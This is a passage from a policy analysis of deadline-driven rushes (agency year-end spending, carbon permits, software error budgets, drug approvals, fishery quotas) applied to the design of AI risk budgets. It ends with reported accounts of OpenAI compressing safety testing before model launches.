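Private firms also do more business at year-end, often for a different reason. A 1998 study by Paul Oyer, summarized by Eichenauer, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their own fiscal year, even after adjusting for seasonal patterns. Firms changed their prices and influenced when customers bought. Salespeople whose pay jumped once they reached a target also offered discounts to close deals in time.

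In these cases the salesperson is trying to reach a target before the count resets, not to use an allowance before it expires, and the customer might well have bought a month later at full price. Companies' own spending looks more like the government's. *Use it or lose it* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that US companies invest more in their fourth fiscal quarter without having better investment opportunities. A company may therefore hurry at the end of a period because of sales targets, internal budgets or both, and the date of a deal alone doesn't show which.

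### From timing to cause

Contract records contain dates and prices but not the reasons for purchases. A surge in December could come from the fiscal deadline, the weather, the Christmas holidays or the school calendar. Comparing countries whose fiscal years end at different times can separate these causes. In a 2020 version of the World Bank study, Eichenauer used historical differences in the donor countries' fiscal years and found that the end of the fiscal year causes the spikes. Together with the calls to the West Coast, this is good evidence that deadlines affect spending.

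It is harder to show that expiring budgets also make spending worse. The German training study comes closest, because budget rules determined who got the extra places. Liebman and Mahoney compare late US projects with early ones that have similar recorded characteristics, but the two groups may differ in ways that no database records. It is also impossible to tell from a contract signed on 29 September whether the agency would have signed it if the money had not been about to expire. Precautionary saving, procrastination and poor planning could all produce the same entry. Separating these causes requires comparing agencies that work under different rules, such as the US Justice Department, which is allowed to keep some of its unspent money for computing projects.

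## Comparisons of rules for unused allowances

In 1992, Congress gave the Justice Department the power to move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund that it can draw on for up to five years for computing and related projects. The department moved $1.8 billion into the fund between 1994 and 2006. Its other purchases follow the ordinary rule, so Liebman and Mahoney could compare the two kinds of spending within the department, and compare both with spending in the rest of the government.

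### The Justice Department's computing money

These shares of spending fell in the last week of September, against 1.9% for an even spread:

| | Computing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, the last-week share is 3.6 percentage points higher for computing than for other purchases, while at the Justice Department it is 5.9 points lower. Liebman and Mahoney add the two gaps to estimate the effect of carry-over at 9.5 points, which is far too large to attribute to chance. Justice's other purchases surge no less than those of other agencies, so better organization doesn't explain the difference. Neither does computing being easier to buy early, since other agencies would then buy it early too.

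That still does not rule out causes specific to computing at the Justice Department, such as an unusually capable purchasing team. The contract records also start in 2004, twelve years after the rule changed, so nobody can use them to check whether the department had a year-end surge in computing spending before it could keep unused money.

There is much less evidence on quality. The IT Dashboard listed 15 Justice Department projects, and only one began in the last week of a fiscal year. That project had the highest score of the 15, 1.6 points above the department's average, whereas last-week projects at other agencies scored 1.9 points below the rest. Liebman and Mahoney report that the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level, but they caution that it rests on one agency and few contracts. Their caution matters more than the significance test, because one more last-week project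 at the department, if it had gone badly, could have reversed the result.

### What carry-over would be worth

To estimate the value of carry-over, Liebman and Mahoney extended their two-period model to an endless series of twelve-month years. They fitted it to data in which September spending was 2.18 times the average of the other months, and the odds of a higher quality score were 0.42 times as high for projects begun in September. Then they changed the carry-over rule and recalculated the simulated agency's spending.

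With full carry-over, Congress could cut the agency's budget by 13% and the agency would still achieve as much as before. This is about two-thirds of the gain from a perfect arrangement, in which the agency would buy everything worth more than its social cost and nothing worth less. To get the remaining third, the agency would also need to borrow from future budgets.

Weaker rules achieve a surprising amount of this:

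| Rule | Share of the gain from full carry-over |
|---|---|
| One-month grace period | 41% |
| Two-month grace period | 66% |
| Three-month grace period | Almost 75% |
| Four-month grace period | 90% |
| 25% chance that Congress honours carry-over | Over 50% |
| 50% chance that Congress honours carry-over | Almost 75% |
| Two-year budgets | 70% |
| Three-year budgets | 90% |

(The three-month figure looks a little low beside its neighbours. Liebman and Mahoney ran a separate simulation for each rule.)

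A small carry-over prevents much of the waste because the agency gives up its worst purchases first. These purchases range from nearly worthless, for the first dollar it keeps, to almost worth making, for the last.

With a grace period, the September rush mostly doesn't move to December, because the agency can spend its old money first. Suppose an agency receives 120 a year, usually spends 10 a month, and has 20 left on 30 September. With a three-month grace period, it pays for its ordinary October and November purchases out of the old 20 and doesn't start spending the new 120 until December. It has then in effect carried over the whole 20, although the rule required that money to be spent by the new year. A grace period fails only when the leftover is larger than what the agency would sensibly buy during the extra months.

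The 13% estimate is less certain than the ranking of the rules. It depends on the disputed fall in quality, and if late projects are only slightly worse than early ones, agencies gain less by keeping unspent money. The model also assumes that precautionary saving explains the whole surge. Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that if agencies procrastinate, a deadline helps by making them finish projects they would otherwise delay, and carry-over would remove that benefit.

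Some agencies may already carry money over informally, by buying goods such as fuel to use later or by "parking" money in a contract that they can redirect after the year ends. Liebman and Mahoney doubt that this is common, since agencies buy little fuel in the last week and parked money would not explain why year-end projects are worse. Where it does happen, a legal right to carry money over would add less.

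### When savings come out of the next budget

Suppose Congress thinks an agency should have 100 to spend next year, and the agency carries over 20. If Congress is free to choose, it will grant only 80. The agency has 100 either way, so it gains nothing by saving. An agency that expects this will spend the 20 in September on whatever it can find, and nobody will use the right to carry money over.

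In the model, Congress does best by committing to grant the same budget every year, however much the agency has saved. Congress benefits from this commitment because it values the agency's spending as much as the agency does and no longer pays for purchases made only to use up leftover money.

Liebman and Mahoney argue that letting agencies keep half their savings, with the other half going to reduce the deficit, is never the best rule. If a saved dollar leaves the agency only 50 cents for next year, the agency will still buy things this September that are worth as little as about 50 cents on the dollar. That is much better than buying things worth 5 cents on the dollar, so an even chance of keeping the money gives most of the benefit of letting the agency keep it for certain.

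A legislature cannot easily promise to ignore a large unspent balance. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn criticized the Justice Department for ending every year with billions of unspent dollars and rolling them over instead of returning them to taxpayers. But Congress has a reason to leave such savings alone, because agencies that lose them once will probably not save again. Liebman and Mahoney suggest leaving carried-over amounts out of the standard budget tables to make the promise easier to keep. This would work by making it harder for legislators to find out how much money an agency has, which is undesirable in a budget and would be more so in a limit on AI risk.

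Carry-over has other drawbacks. An agency whose money expires every year has to come back to Congress every year, and Congress may want that control. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years and sets no time limit for any other purpose. For carry-over to reduce year-end spending, savings also have to stay with the office that made them. If headquarters can take an office's leftovers in October, the office has the same reason to spend them in September as it would if Congress took them.

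### Carry-over in other governments

Canada lets its agencies carry over up to 5% of their budgets, and Oklahoma and Washington State also allow some carry-over. Liebman and Mahoney list these schemes but give no results for them.

The little evidence available looks less encouraging than the Justice Department's. In the United States, the extra spending in the last week is roughly 1% of all federal spending, so a surge of that size would fit easily within a 5% carryover limit. Yet in 2012 the Canadian minister in charge of the Treasury Board was still calling for an end to "March Madness". The complaint doesn't show the size of the rush to spend, which may have been smaller than before. Baumann's more direct evidence from the UK suggests that the surge hardly changed after departments gained the right to carry money over.

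The UK result could mean that officials procrastinate, as Baumann thinks. It could also mean that departments expected the Treasury to consider their savings when setting later budgets, in which case they behaved as Liebman and Mahoney's model predicts. Spending records can't separate these explanations because they don't show what officials expected, but a laboratory experiment could do so by fixing participants' future budgets in advance, so that saving couldn't reduce them.

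### Emission permits that expired in 2007

The rules above all concern money, whereas the European Union's carbon market limits a harm. A company in the scheme needs one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it can buy permits from companies that have more than they need. In the market's first phase, from 2005 to 2007, companies could move permits between years, but they could not keep any for 2008.

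The carbon price fell in two stages. In the first, it dropped from €30 a tonne on 24 April 2006 to €11.50 on 2 May, after several countries reported that their 2005 emissions were well below expectations, and then recovered to about €14, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). Governments in the 15 older member states had issued over 5% more permits than companies needed, and those in the ten that joined in 2004 had issued over 20% more, according to figures compiled in Ellerman and Joskow's *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (2008).

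In the second stage, the price of a first-phase permit fell to about 10 cents by September 2007, while a permit for delivery in December 2008 cost about €20, according to Ifri, a French institute for international relations. Each permit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, but the later one cost about 200 times as much because it was still valid in 2008.

Oversupply made first-phase permits cheap, but they would not have become nearly worthless if companies had been able to keep them for 2008. Anyone with a spare permit would have held it instead of selling it for 10 cents. The 2008 price would then have been below €20, since the spare permits would have added to the supply. In *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, Alberola and Chevallier find statistical evidence that the decisions by France and Poland to forbid carry-over, along with the oversupply, help explain the low first-phase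 prices.

Cheap carbon permits change which power plants are worth running, but they don't give companies a reason to emit just to use the permits up, because a plant's owner gains only from the electricity. Suppose an old coal plant emits one tonne for each unit of electricity and earns €5 on that unit before paying for the permit. The owner shuts the plant down when permits cost €20 a tonne and runs it when they cost 10 cents. An expiring limit on harm can therefore increase harm even if nobody tries to use up the allowance, because unused allowance loses most of its value near the end of the window and marginal activities become worth doing.

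From 2008, companies could carry permits into later phases. The financial crisis then cut industrial output and left them with another surplus. A timeline by Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, records that first-phase prices fell "to near zero" and that the crisis only kept later prices low. This fits the idea that unused permits keep some value when they can be carried over, although the two periods also differed in their caps and economic conditions.

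Carry-over kept companies from treating their spare permits as worthless, but it also let them use permits saved during the recession to emit more in later years. The EU eventually set up a reserve to take surplus permits off the market.

### Error budgets in software

Software companies limit harm over much shorter windows. Google sets a reliability target, called a service level objective (SLO), for each service and treats the permitted shortfall as an *error budget*. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it can fail up to 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget.

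The error budget governs when teams may release new software, because changes to a service are the most common cause of outages. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team can keep releasing while it has budget left, but must halt nearly all changes and releases if it has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks. Error budgets resemble an AI risk budget more closely than any government account does, because the allowance is an amount of failure and developers use it up by releasing things.

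Google wants a service to beat its availability target, "but not by much", according to its *Embracing Risk*, because a large unused budget means missed chances to add features, tidy up old code or cut costs. If a service meets its target with happy customers and little manual work, *Implementing SLOs* suggests that the team could relax its release procedures and move faster, or reassign its engineers to a service that needs them more.

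Teams can count the budget over a calendar month or quarter, or over a rolling window. Google's argument for rolling windows is that customers who suffer a big outage on the last day of a month don't forget it the next day. Calendar windows suit business planning better, but in the middle of a quarter a team has to estimate how much budget it will need for the rest of it. The same uncertainty leads an agency to save in the spring. Google has found a four-week rolling window to be a good general choice, and prefers whole weeks so that every window contains the same number of weekends.

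A rolling window has no single date on which the whole unused budget expires. A team with no failures in the window has its full budget today and will still have it tomorrow if it does nothing, so it has no more reason to make a risky release on the 31st of the month than on the 12th. It also can't accumulate more than one full budget, however long it goes without a failure.

Calendar windows can also cause a rush just after the reset. Codemia's *SLOs and Error Budgets in Practice* describes a team with a 99.9% monthly target that kept using up its error budget in the first week. The team then froze releases until the end of the month and shipped the whole backlog of finished work on the 1st. Outages clustered at the start of every month until the team switched to a rolling 30-day window. This is one anecdote about an unnamed team, but it is plausible that running out of budget early can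 cause a rush after the reset, even with no allowance left over.

Federal agencies are a weak comparison because their spending also jumps in the first week of October. Liebman and Mahoney found that computing projects begun in that week scored slightly better than others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A rush after a reset may be harmless if people have had time to prepare, but dangerous if they release many untested changes together, as on Codemia's team.

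### Taking Chubby down on purpose

Google deliberately uses up what is left of the allowance for Chubby, an internal service that other Google programs rely on to coordinate their work across many machines. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers elsewhere in the company began to build programs that could not function without it. When it did fail, those programs failed too, often in ways the public noticed.

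Google's engineers now make sure Chubby meets its target without greatly exceeding it. If a quarter's real failures have not brought availability below the target, they take the service down themselves. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains the practice under the advice "Don't overachieve". People come to depend on the reliability they get, whatever the published target is, and a planned outage exposes that dependence soon after it develops.

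*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a similar exercise with a set of test servers. These servers were meant for experiments and could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to start fixing them, but some services had come to depend on them. Every quarter, the engineers in charge send out a warning and then block nearly all access for several hours. If the block causes a major problem, they can reverse it quickly. Afterwards, they list the services that should not have been using the servers and help the owners move those services elsewhere.

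Google's planned Chubby outages look like December fever, but they are useful in themselves. Google would still have reason to take Chubby down if unused downtime carried over indefinitely, because other services' hidden dependence on it would remain. A small failure, planned for a time when engineers are ready, can also prevent a larger one later, but this reasoning fails for any harm that cannot be undone.

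### The affordable rate near the end of a window

Software can also pace an error budget automatically. *BACC* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sets how many copies of a cloud service to run as demand changes. Running more copies costs money, and running fewer makes slow or failed responses more likely. The system has a limit on failures over a fixed period and adjusts its caution according to how much of that limit it has used.

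Part of the method is to work out what failure rate the remaining budget can bear. Leaving aside a small reserve for the time that new copies take to start, the formula is

affordable rate = (failures allowed − failures so far) / units remaining,

where a unit is a request or a minute, depending on the service's target. Suppose the limit is 10 failures in 1,000 units, or 1%. If 2 failures have occurred after 900 units, the service can afford 8 in the last 100, a rate of 8%. If it had used its budget evenly, it would have had 9 failures by then and could afford one more, which is 1%.

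The affordable rate climbs steeply if the good run continues:

| Units elapsed, with 2 failures so far | Affordable failure rate for the rest |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1% |
| 500 | 1.6% |
| 900 | 8% |
| 950 | 16% |
| 990 | 80% |
| 992 | 100% |

With eight units left in the window, the service could fail on every one of them and still comply. One unit after the reset, the failure rate its allowance permits is back to about 1%, even though neither the service nor its customers have changed.

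Liu and colleagues do not tell the system to aim for these rates. The calculation serves as a safeguard that makes the system more cautious when the budget is running low, and a separate rule relaxes its caution gradually while failures stay below the limit. The relaxation can go a long way. In a 24-hour test with a 5% limit on failures, the system was prepared to run a 31.7% chance of underestimating demand when a burst of requests arrived an hour before the end. The safeguard then cut this to 12.8%. (An underestimate doesn't always cause a failure, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 5%.)

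When Liu and colleagues kept the level of caution fixed, the service met its target in all 20 simulated settings but left between 42% and 100% of the failure budget unused. Adjusting the caution to use this slack cut the average number of copies by up to 35%, and the service still met every target. The full system still left between 3% and 86% of the budget unused, depending on the workload and the target.

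This is sensible if a failure does the same damage whenever it happens and the operator really is content with 10 in every 1,000. But it makes the limit close to a target. In the example, a service that continued at 1% after 900 units would have about 3 failures in total, while one that used its full allowance would have 10. The rule permits the extra 7 failures, but they still harm customers.

Carry-over would remove the reason to hurry, but it would still let the operator use the remaining failures later. Suppose a service is allowed 10 failures per 1,000 units and has 3 in the first period. If the unused 7 carried over, it could have 17 in the next period, for a total of 20, the same as if it had used the full allowance in each period. If the 7 lapsed unused, the total would be at most 13. Expiry is harmful for an agency's budget because the agency spends leftover money on poor purchases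 in September. With a failure allowance, expiry does some good if the operator leaves the remainder unused, but it is difficult to get the operator to do so.

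## Safety records from drug approval and fishing

Hurried work in drug approval and commercial fishing can injure or kill people, whereas a bad September contract wastes money and a burst of failed web requests annoys customers. Drug regulators hurry before dates that aren't formal deadlines, and fishing crews hurry because rivals can take their share. An AI risk budget could create both kinds of pressure, even if unused allowances never expired.

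In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied when regulators approve new medicines and how safe those medicines turn out to be. They used 3,312 US drug applications from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 to 2014.

### Approvals before holidays and month-ends

An even spread would put 8.5% of a year's approvals in December. The actual share was 15.07% in the United States and 21.06% elsewhere, which is 2.0 and 2.9 times the average for the other months. Regulators also favoured the last third of each month, when they approved 45.5% more drugs than in an earlier third in the United States and 50.5% more abroad. (The last third is slightly longer on average, but only by about 4%.)

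Approvals also vary with local holidays. In the week before Thanksgiving, they rise in the United States and dip slightly in the other countries. Before the Lunar New Year, they fall in the United States and Europe and rise in the Asian countries, though the evidence for the rise is weaker. A seasonal cycle in drug development could not easily produce both patterns.

None of these regulators had an allowance that was about to expire. Their formal targets are for how long each review takes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application within ten months and a priority one within six, and Europe and Japan have different periods. Each period starts when the company applies, so the deadlines fall on different dates for different drugs. Cohen and colleagues found no country with a quota for the calendar year. The FDA publicizes how many drugs it approves, but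 it counts them by fiscal year, which ends in September, so a reviewer trying to raise the annual total would hurry in that month.

They conclude that reviewers want to clear their desks before a break or a new year. If so, a date that people treat as an ending is enough to cause a rush. Carry-over wouldn't prevent this rush, because the reviewers have no allowance to carry over, and neither would a rolling window, because the calendar year would still end.

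### Side effects of drugs approved in a rush

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the authorities. Cohen and colleagues compared the number of these *adverse event* reports among drugs that treat the same disease and that regulators approved in the same year. Relative to other drugs, those approved just before an informal deadline had these differences:

| When regulators approved the drug | US reports | EU reports |
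|---|---|---|
| December | +23% | +18% |
| Last third of any month | +24% | +8% |
| Week before Thanksgiving | +144% | −27% |

The US figure for December and the European figures for month-ends and Thanksgiving are statistically significant only at the 10% level, so any one of them could fairly easily be due to chance.

A popular drug gets more reports because more people take it. When Cohen and colleagues adjusted the US figures for number of prescriptions and priority status, with slightly looser controls for disease and year, the December excess grew to about 41%.

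Drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to have unusual chemistry or to act on a new biological target, which suggests that reviewers weren't leaving their hardest cases until the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues also tested whether companies time their weakest applications to reach a busy reviewer in December. They took drugs approved after 1998 and worked out when each decision would have been due if the review had taken exactly the target time. The excess reports were for drugs that reviewers actually approved in December, whenever they were due, and drugs due in December had no more reports than others.

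The increase in reports was also larger when the December rush was larger. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each drug approved that month had roughly 10% more reports, in both the United States and Europe.

US reviewers have no reason to rush approvals before the Lunar New Year, so drugs they approved in the week before it should have ordinary safety records. Instead, those drugs had 67% more reported deaths and 66% more reports of serious harm, compared with 24% and 29% for December approvals. A single week contains few approvals, so one or two widely used drugs may explain this. Cohen and colleagues also enter a drug once for every disease it treats, and their margins of error do not account for this repetition, so all their results are probably less certain than they appear. The December excess is more believable than the Thanksgiving one because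 it covers far more drugs and appears in both the US and Europe, but its size is uncertain.

From that excess, they estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is based on the 77 drugs that US and EU regulators approve in an average December. A drug approved at another time has about 1,200 reports, so a 20% excess on 77 drugs comes to about 18,500 extra reports. In the US, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. The higher figures come from other assumptions.

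This calculation is very rough. A report records a suspicion that a drug did harm, and many patients who die while taking a drug would have died anyway, but many real side effects go unreported. The 1,200 reports also seem to be a drug's total over several years, so 1,400 is better read as the eventual toll from one December's approvals. The calculation leaves out the patients who were helped by getting a drug earlier. Cohen and colleagues accept that hasty reviews could even do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious, but they point out that no sensible policy would relax standards only before holidays.

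### Why hurried reviewers approve

A reviewer in a hurry could reject a drug as quickly as approve it. Cohen and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. The reviewer knows the probability p that a drug is safe, and can approve it, reject it, or delay the decision, at a loss of d, to find out for certain. Approving a drug brings the reviewer a benefit R, and approving an unsafe one brings a loss C, which is larger than R.

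Approving at once is worth R − (1 − p)C on average. Waiting is worth pR − d, because the reviewer will then approve the drug only if it is safe. The reviewer therefore approves at once if p is above 1 − d/(C − R), rejects at once if p is below d/R, and waits if p is in between.

Suppose R is 1, C is 5 and delay normally costs 0.2. The reviewer approves drugs with more than a 95% chance of being safe, rejects those with less than a 20% chance, and studies the rest further. If delay costs 0.6 in December, the approval threshold falls to 85% and the rejection threshold rises to 60%. The reviewer would study a drug with a 90% chance of being safe further in May but approve it immediately in December, even though one in ten such drugs is dangerous.

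The same model predicts hasty rejections, since a drug with a 50% chance would also get more study in May but be rejected immediately in December. Cohen and colleagues could not test this because they had no dates for rejections, but they suspect that informal pressure favours approval. An agency can count and announce its approvals, while companies and patient groups protest when it rejects a drug. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented.

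Outside assessors of AI risk might face similar pressure. If they hurried, they could underestimate the risk, and a developer could exceed its risk budget while the official figure stayed within the limit. By contrast, a purchasing officer who rushes wastes part of the budget but leaves the accounts accurate.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. One would cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. This would hardly affect the United States, where December approvals are about 1.95 times the average of the other months. The other would give drugs approved just before a year-end, month-end or long holiday a further review soon afterwards, before they go on sale. This second remedy looks more useful for AI assessments because it would check hasty judgments directly.

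### Formal review deadlines

The FDA's review deadlines date from a 1992 law, and researchers disagree about whether the deadlines have made drugs less safe. As Cohen and colleagues recount, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once on sale. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008) challenged the finding in a letter.

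The published FDA figures behind their challenge cover 314 new drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2004. Reviewers approved 88 of them in roughly the last two months before the deadline. Five of those 88 (5.7%) later came off the market for safety reasons, compared with six of the other 226 (2.7%). Of the 88, 11.4% later received a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 8.4% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant.

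These numbers are too small to settle the argument. The withdrawal rate is twice as high for the deadline approvals, which is the direction Carpenter and his co-authors would expect. But if the FDA had approved just one of those five withdrawn drugs a few months earlier, the rates would have been 4.6% and 3.1%.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, later examined 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. They found no link between when in the review period a drug was approved and whether it later received a boxed warning or was withdrawn. The sample included only 30 boxed warnings and 11 withdrawals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers were FDA officials studying their own agency's record (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*).

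They did find that priority drugs, which get the shorter review, were about 3.5 times as likely to receive a later boxed warning. That doesn't show that short reviews are dangerous, because priority drugs often treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept greater risk.

The evidence on formal deadlines is therefore weaker than the evidence on December, though partly because it relies on a stricter measure of harm. Drug withdrawals are rare but clearly serious, whereas adverse event reports are plentiful but much harder to trace to a cause.

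### The race to fish

Fishery managers limit the total catch so that fish stocks survive. If one limit covers the whole fleet and the season closes when the fleet reaches it, each boat has to catch its fish before the others do. Economists call this the *race to fish*.

Suppose ten boats share a limit of 100 tonnes and each can catch 2 tonnes a day. If they all sail every day, the season lasts five days and each boat catches 10 tonnes. If one boat stays in port for the first two days because of a storm, the others catch 36 tonnes. The remaining 64 tonnes last 3.2 days, so the cautious boat catches 6.4 tonnes and loses more than a third of its income for the season.

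If each boat instead has its own quota of 10 tonnes and 200 days to catch it, a boat that waits out the storm loses two days but no fish. Such *individual fishing quotas* replaced shared limits in several US fisheries from the 1990s onwards, mainly to protect fish stocks and reduce the number of boats.

US West Coast boats that catch sablefish with pots and longlines made this change in 2001. Their main season had lasted five to ten days a year in the late 1990s, and within a few years of the change it lasted seven months. *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (Pfeiffer and Gratz, 2016) found that the average annual rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79%.

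Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (2022), in *A Safer Catch?*, extended this work to eight US fisheries, including sablefish. They counted a day as windy if the average wind speed at a boat's port was above 7.5 metres per second on the West Coast, or above 10 in Alaska, where the boats are equipped for rougher weather. Where they could, they compared the change in windy trips after the new quotas with the change in a similar fleet whose rules had stayed much the same. For sablefish, the comparison fleet caught the same fish under other limits. Shared changes in storms or fish prices should have affected both fleets, so the difference between the two fleets' changes in windy trips is the estimated effect of the quotas.

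The share of sablefish trips that began on windy days fell by about 40%, much less than the 79% drop in the other study, but the two figures may measure different things. A boat that spreads a few trips over seven months will be at sea on a smaller fraction of windy days than one that fishes all through an eight-day season, even if its skipper ignores the forecast. If the 79% is a drop in that fraction, part of it reflects the longer season rather than more caution. The share of trips is less affected by season length, so 40% is probably the more reliable measure of how much more cautious the crews became.

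In their model of daily decisions, high wind reduced the odds of a sablefish boat setting out by 28% during the short seasons and by 71% under individual quotas.

### When an individual limit was not enough

The sablefish boats also had individual limits for a few years before 2001, but these did not stop the race. Congress had put a moratorium on new quota programmes in 1996, and managers took this to cover any scheme that gave boats enough time to catch their allocations. From 1997 they gave each boat a catch limit but kept the main season too short for the fleet as a whole to reach it. Crews still had to fish as fast as they could because the season would end before they caught their full allocation.

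Later each year, managers divided the remaining fish among the boats for a "mop-up" season. The openings were short, but the allocations were so small that crews had plenty of time. The share of windy trips in these mop-up seasons was about 70% lower than in the main seasons before 2001, after adjusting for the comparison fleet. Because the same boats fished both seasons in the same year, a change in the fleet is unlikely to explain the difference. A developer with its own risk budget could hurry for the same reason crews did in the main seasons if the window were too short for the testing a release needed.

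Alaska's crab boats had even less time. The king crab season lasted four to six days a year from 2001 to 2004, and the snow and tanner crab season shrank from 31 days in 2001 to six in early 2005. According to a 2019 study by Petesch and Pfeiffer, cited by Pfeiffer and colleagues, nearly every boat set out on the first day, and many made no other trip. After individual quotas began in 2005, king crab boats had about three months to fish and snow crab boats had more than seven.

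Pfeiffer and colleagues report that the rate of windy trips for snow and tanner crab then fell by about 44%, although the coefficient in their table corresponds to a 55% fall. They had no suitable comparison fleet after 2005, so other changes could have contributed, including a fall in the number of boats from 188 to 72. But before 2005, some boats fished for the same crab under a community programme with quota-like rules, and they took about 40% fewer windy trips than boats in the race. This suggests that the quotas made a difference.

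### Fisheries where quotas did not help

The results differ widely across the eight fisheries. Two of them, Gulf of Mexico red snapper and the grouper and tilefish complex, appear together here because many boats catch both on the same trip:

| Fishery | Rules before individual quotas | Change in rate of windy trips |
|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | Season of about 8 days | Down about 40% |
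| Alaska snow and tanner crab | Season of about 16 days | Down about 44% |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | Shared annual limits, with red snapper open for a few days each month | Down about a third |
| Atlantic scallops, small-boat fleet | Open access, then shared quarterly limits | Down about 24% |
| Alaska king crab | Season of about 4.5 days | No clear change |
| Pacific whiting | Shared annual limit | No clear change |
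| West Coast groundfish trawl | Two-month limits on each boat's catch | Up more than 50% |

A quota lets a crew wait for good weather only if nothing else rushes them. King crab crews still hurried because they wanted to finish before starting on snow crab. Many whiting boats leave for Alaska's pollock season in June, so a longer whiting season is of limited use to them. Similarly, an AI developer with plenty of allowance left would still have reason to hurry if it feared that a competitor would release first.

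The scallop fishery comes closest to an industry-wide risk budget with fixed windows. In 2008 and 2009, managers set a shared catch limit for each quarter and closed the fishery once boats reached it, as happened in every quarter of 2009. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimate how much extra revenue a boat would need to expect before setting out on a windy day. This amount fell from about $2,300 before the quarterly limits to $1,500 under them, as expected if boats were racing to fish before the closure. It rose to about $6,000 under individual quotas.

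But the share of windy trips did not rise while the quarterly limits were in force. Managers had excluded many boats from the fishery at the same time, which may have reduced the competition. Fishers' reluctance to sail in high wind also barely changed when the figure later rose to $6,000. The figure rose because they had become less eager to sail on days when they expected a large catch, so it would have taken more money to tempt them out. The scallop fishery therefore provides only weak evidence that a shared quarterly limit makes people take more risks.

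The groundfish trawlers are the most surprising case. Before 2011, each boat could land only a set amount of each species in any two-month period. These individual caps with short windows spread fishing across the year. Annual individual quotas then replaced them, and crews packed their fishing into less of the year, partly to leave time for crab, shrimp and salmon, where boats still had no quotas of their own. The share of trips that began in high wind rose by more than half, but total days at sea fell, so the number of windy trips may not have risen as much. Pfeiffer and colleagues are cautious about this estimate because the trawlers and the comparison fleets were on different trends before the change.

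Individual caps with short windows may therefore make dangerous work steadier, if people have enough time to use each allowance. The study measures trips in windy weather by year, so it can't show whether trawler crews hurried in the last days of each two-month period, as an agency with an expiring budget would.

Windy trips are also only a stand-in for deaths, though a reasonable one, since severe weather contributed to 61% of fatal vessel accidents in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Crews chose to race even though they were risking their own lives, whereas most people at risk from an AI catastrophe would have no say in when a developer released its model.

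### How these rushes differ from a year-end surge

An agency with an expiring budget saves money early, then hurries to spend the rest before the deadline. Drug reviewers also hurry at the end, although they have nothing saved that could expire. Boats that share a catch limit have no reason to hold back, because other boats can catch whatever they leave. They rush as soon as the season opens, so little of the limit is left to rush for at the end.

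The same could happen with a shared AI risk budget. Suppose three developers share a risk allowance of 1% a month. One has a model that carries a 0.4% risk now, or 0.25% after two more weeks of testing. If its two rivals each release a model with a 0.4% risk in the first week, only 0.2% remains, which is too little for the third model even after the extra testing. The developer can be sure of staying within the allowance only by releasing its model at the start of the month, without that testing.

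If each developer had its own third of the allowance, about 0.33%, the untested model would break the limit and the tested one would fit within it on any day of the month. The AI Futures Project's threshold similarly applies to each company separately. Christoph's proposal caps computing power across the whole industry, but a developer that already holds permits can't lose them to a faster rival. Separate allowances remove the reason to race for a place under the cap, but they bring back leftover allowance. In this example, the careful developer would end the month with 0.08% unused.

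## How AI developers behave when a release date presses

No AI developer is known to have worked under an expiring risk allowance, so the evidence from AI companies is indirect, mostly accounts of what happened to safety work when a launch date or a rival was close. A company that misses a launch date may lose time and customers, but it doesn't lose permission to take risks. In that respect, a launch date is more like a drug reviewer's Christmas break than the end of the fiscal year, when a federal agency can lose money it hasn't spent.

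### Tests that OpenAI shortened

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks announced in 2023. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried in July 2024, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests, and the testers fitted them into a single week. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began.

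An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners", and that it would allow more time in future. A representative of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough but the timing was "squeezed", and that the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

The team had expected the problem. In April, it agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. It also held practice runs and had evaluators ready in several cities. These preparations make the single week of testing less reckless than it sounds. But under the plan, OpenAI would still launch some version whatever the tests found, and the team had to warn the advisers reviewing the results that they would have little time.

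By April 2025, the pressure came more from rivals. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces a Financial Times report based on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI had also promised to test versions of its models specially trained on dangerous subjects such as virology, but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model.

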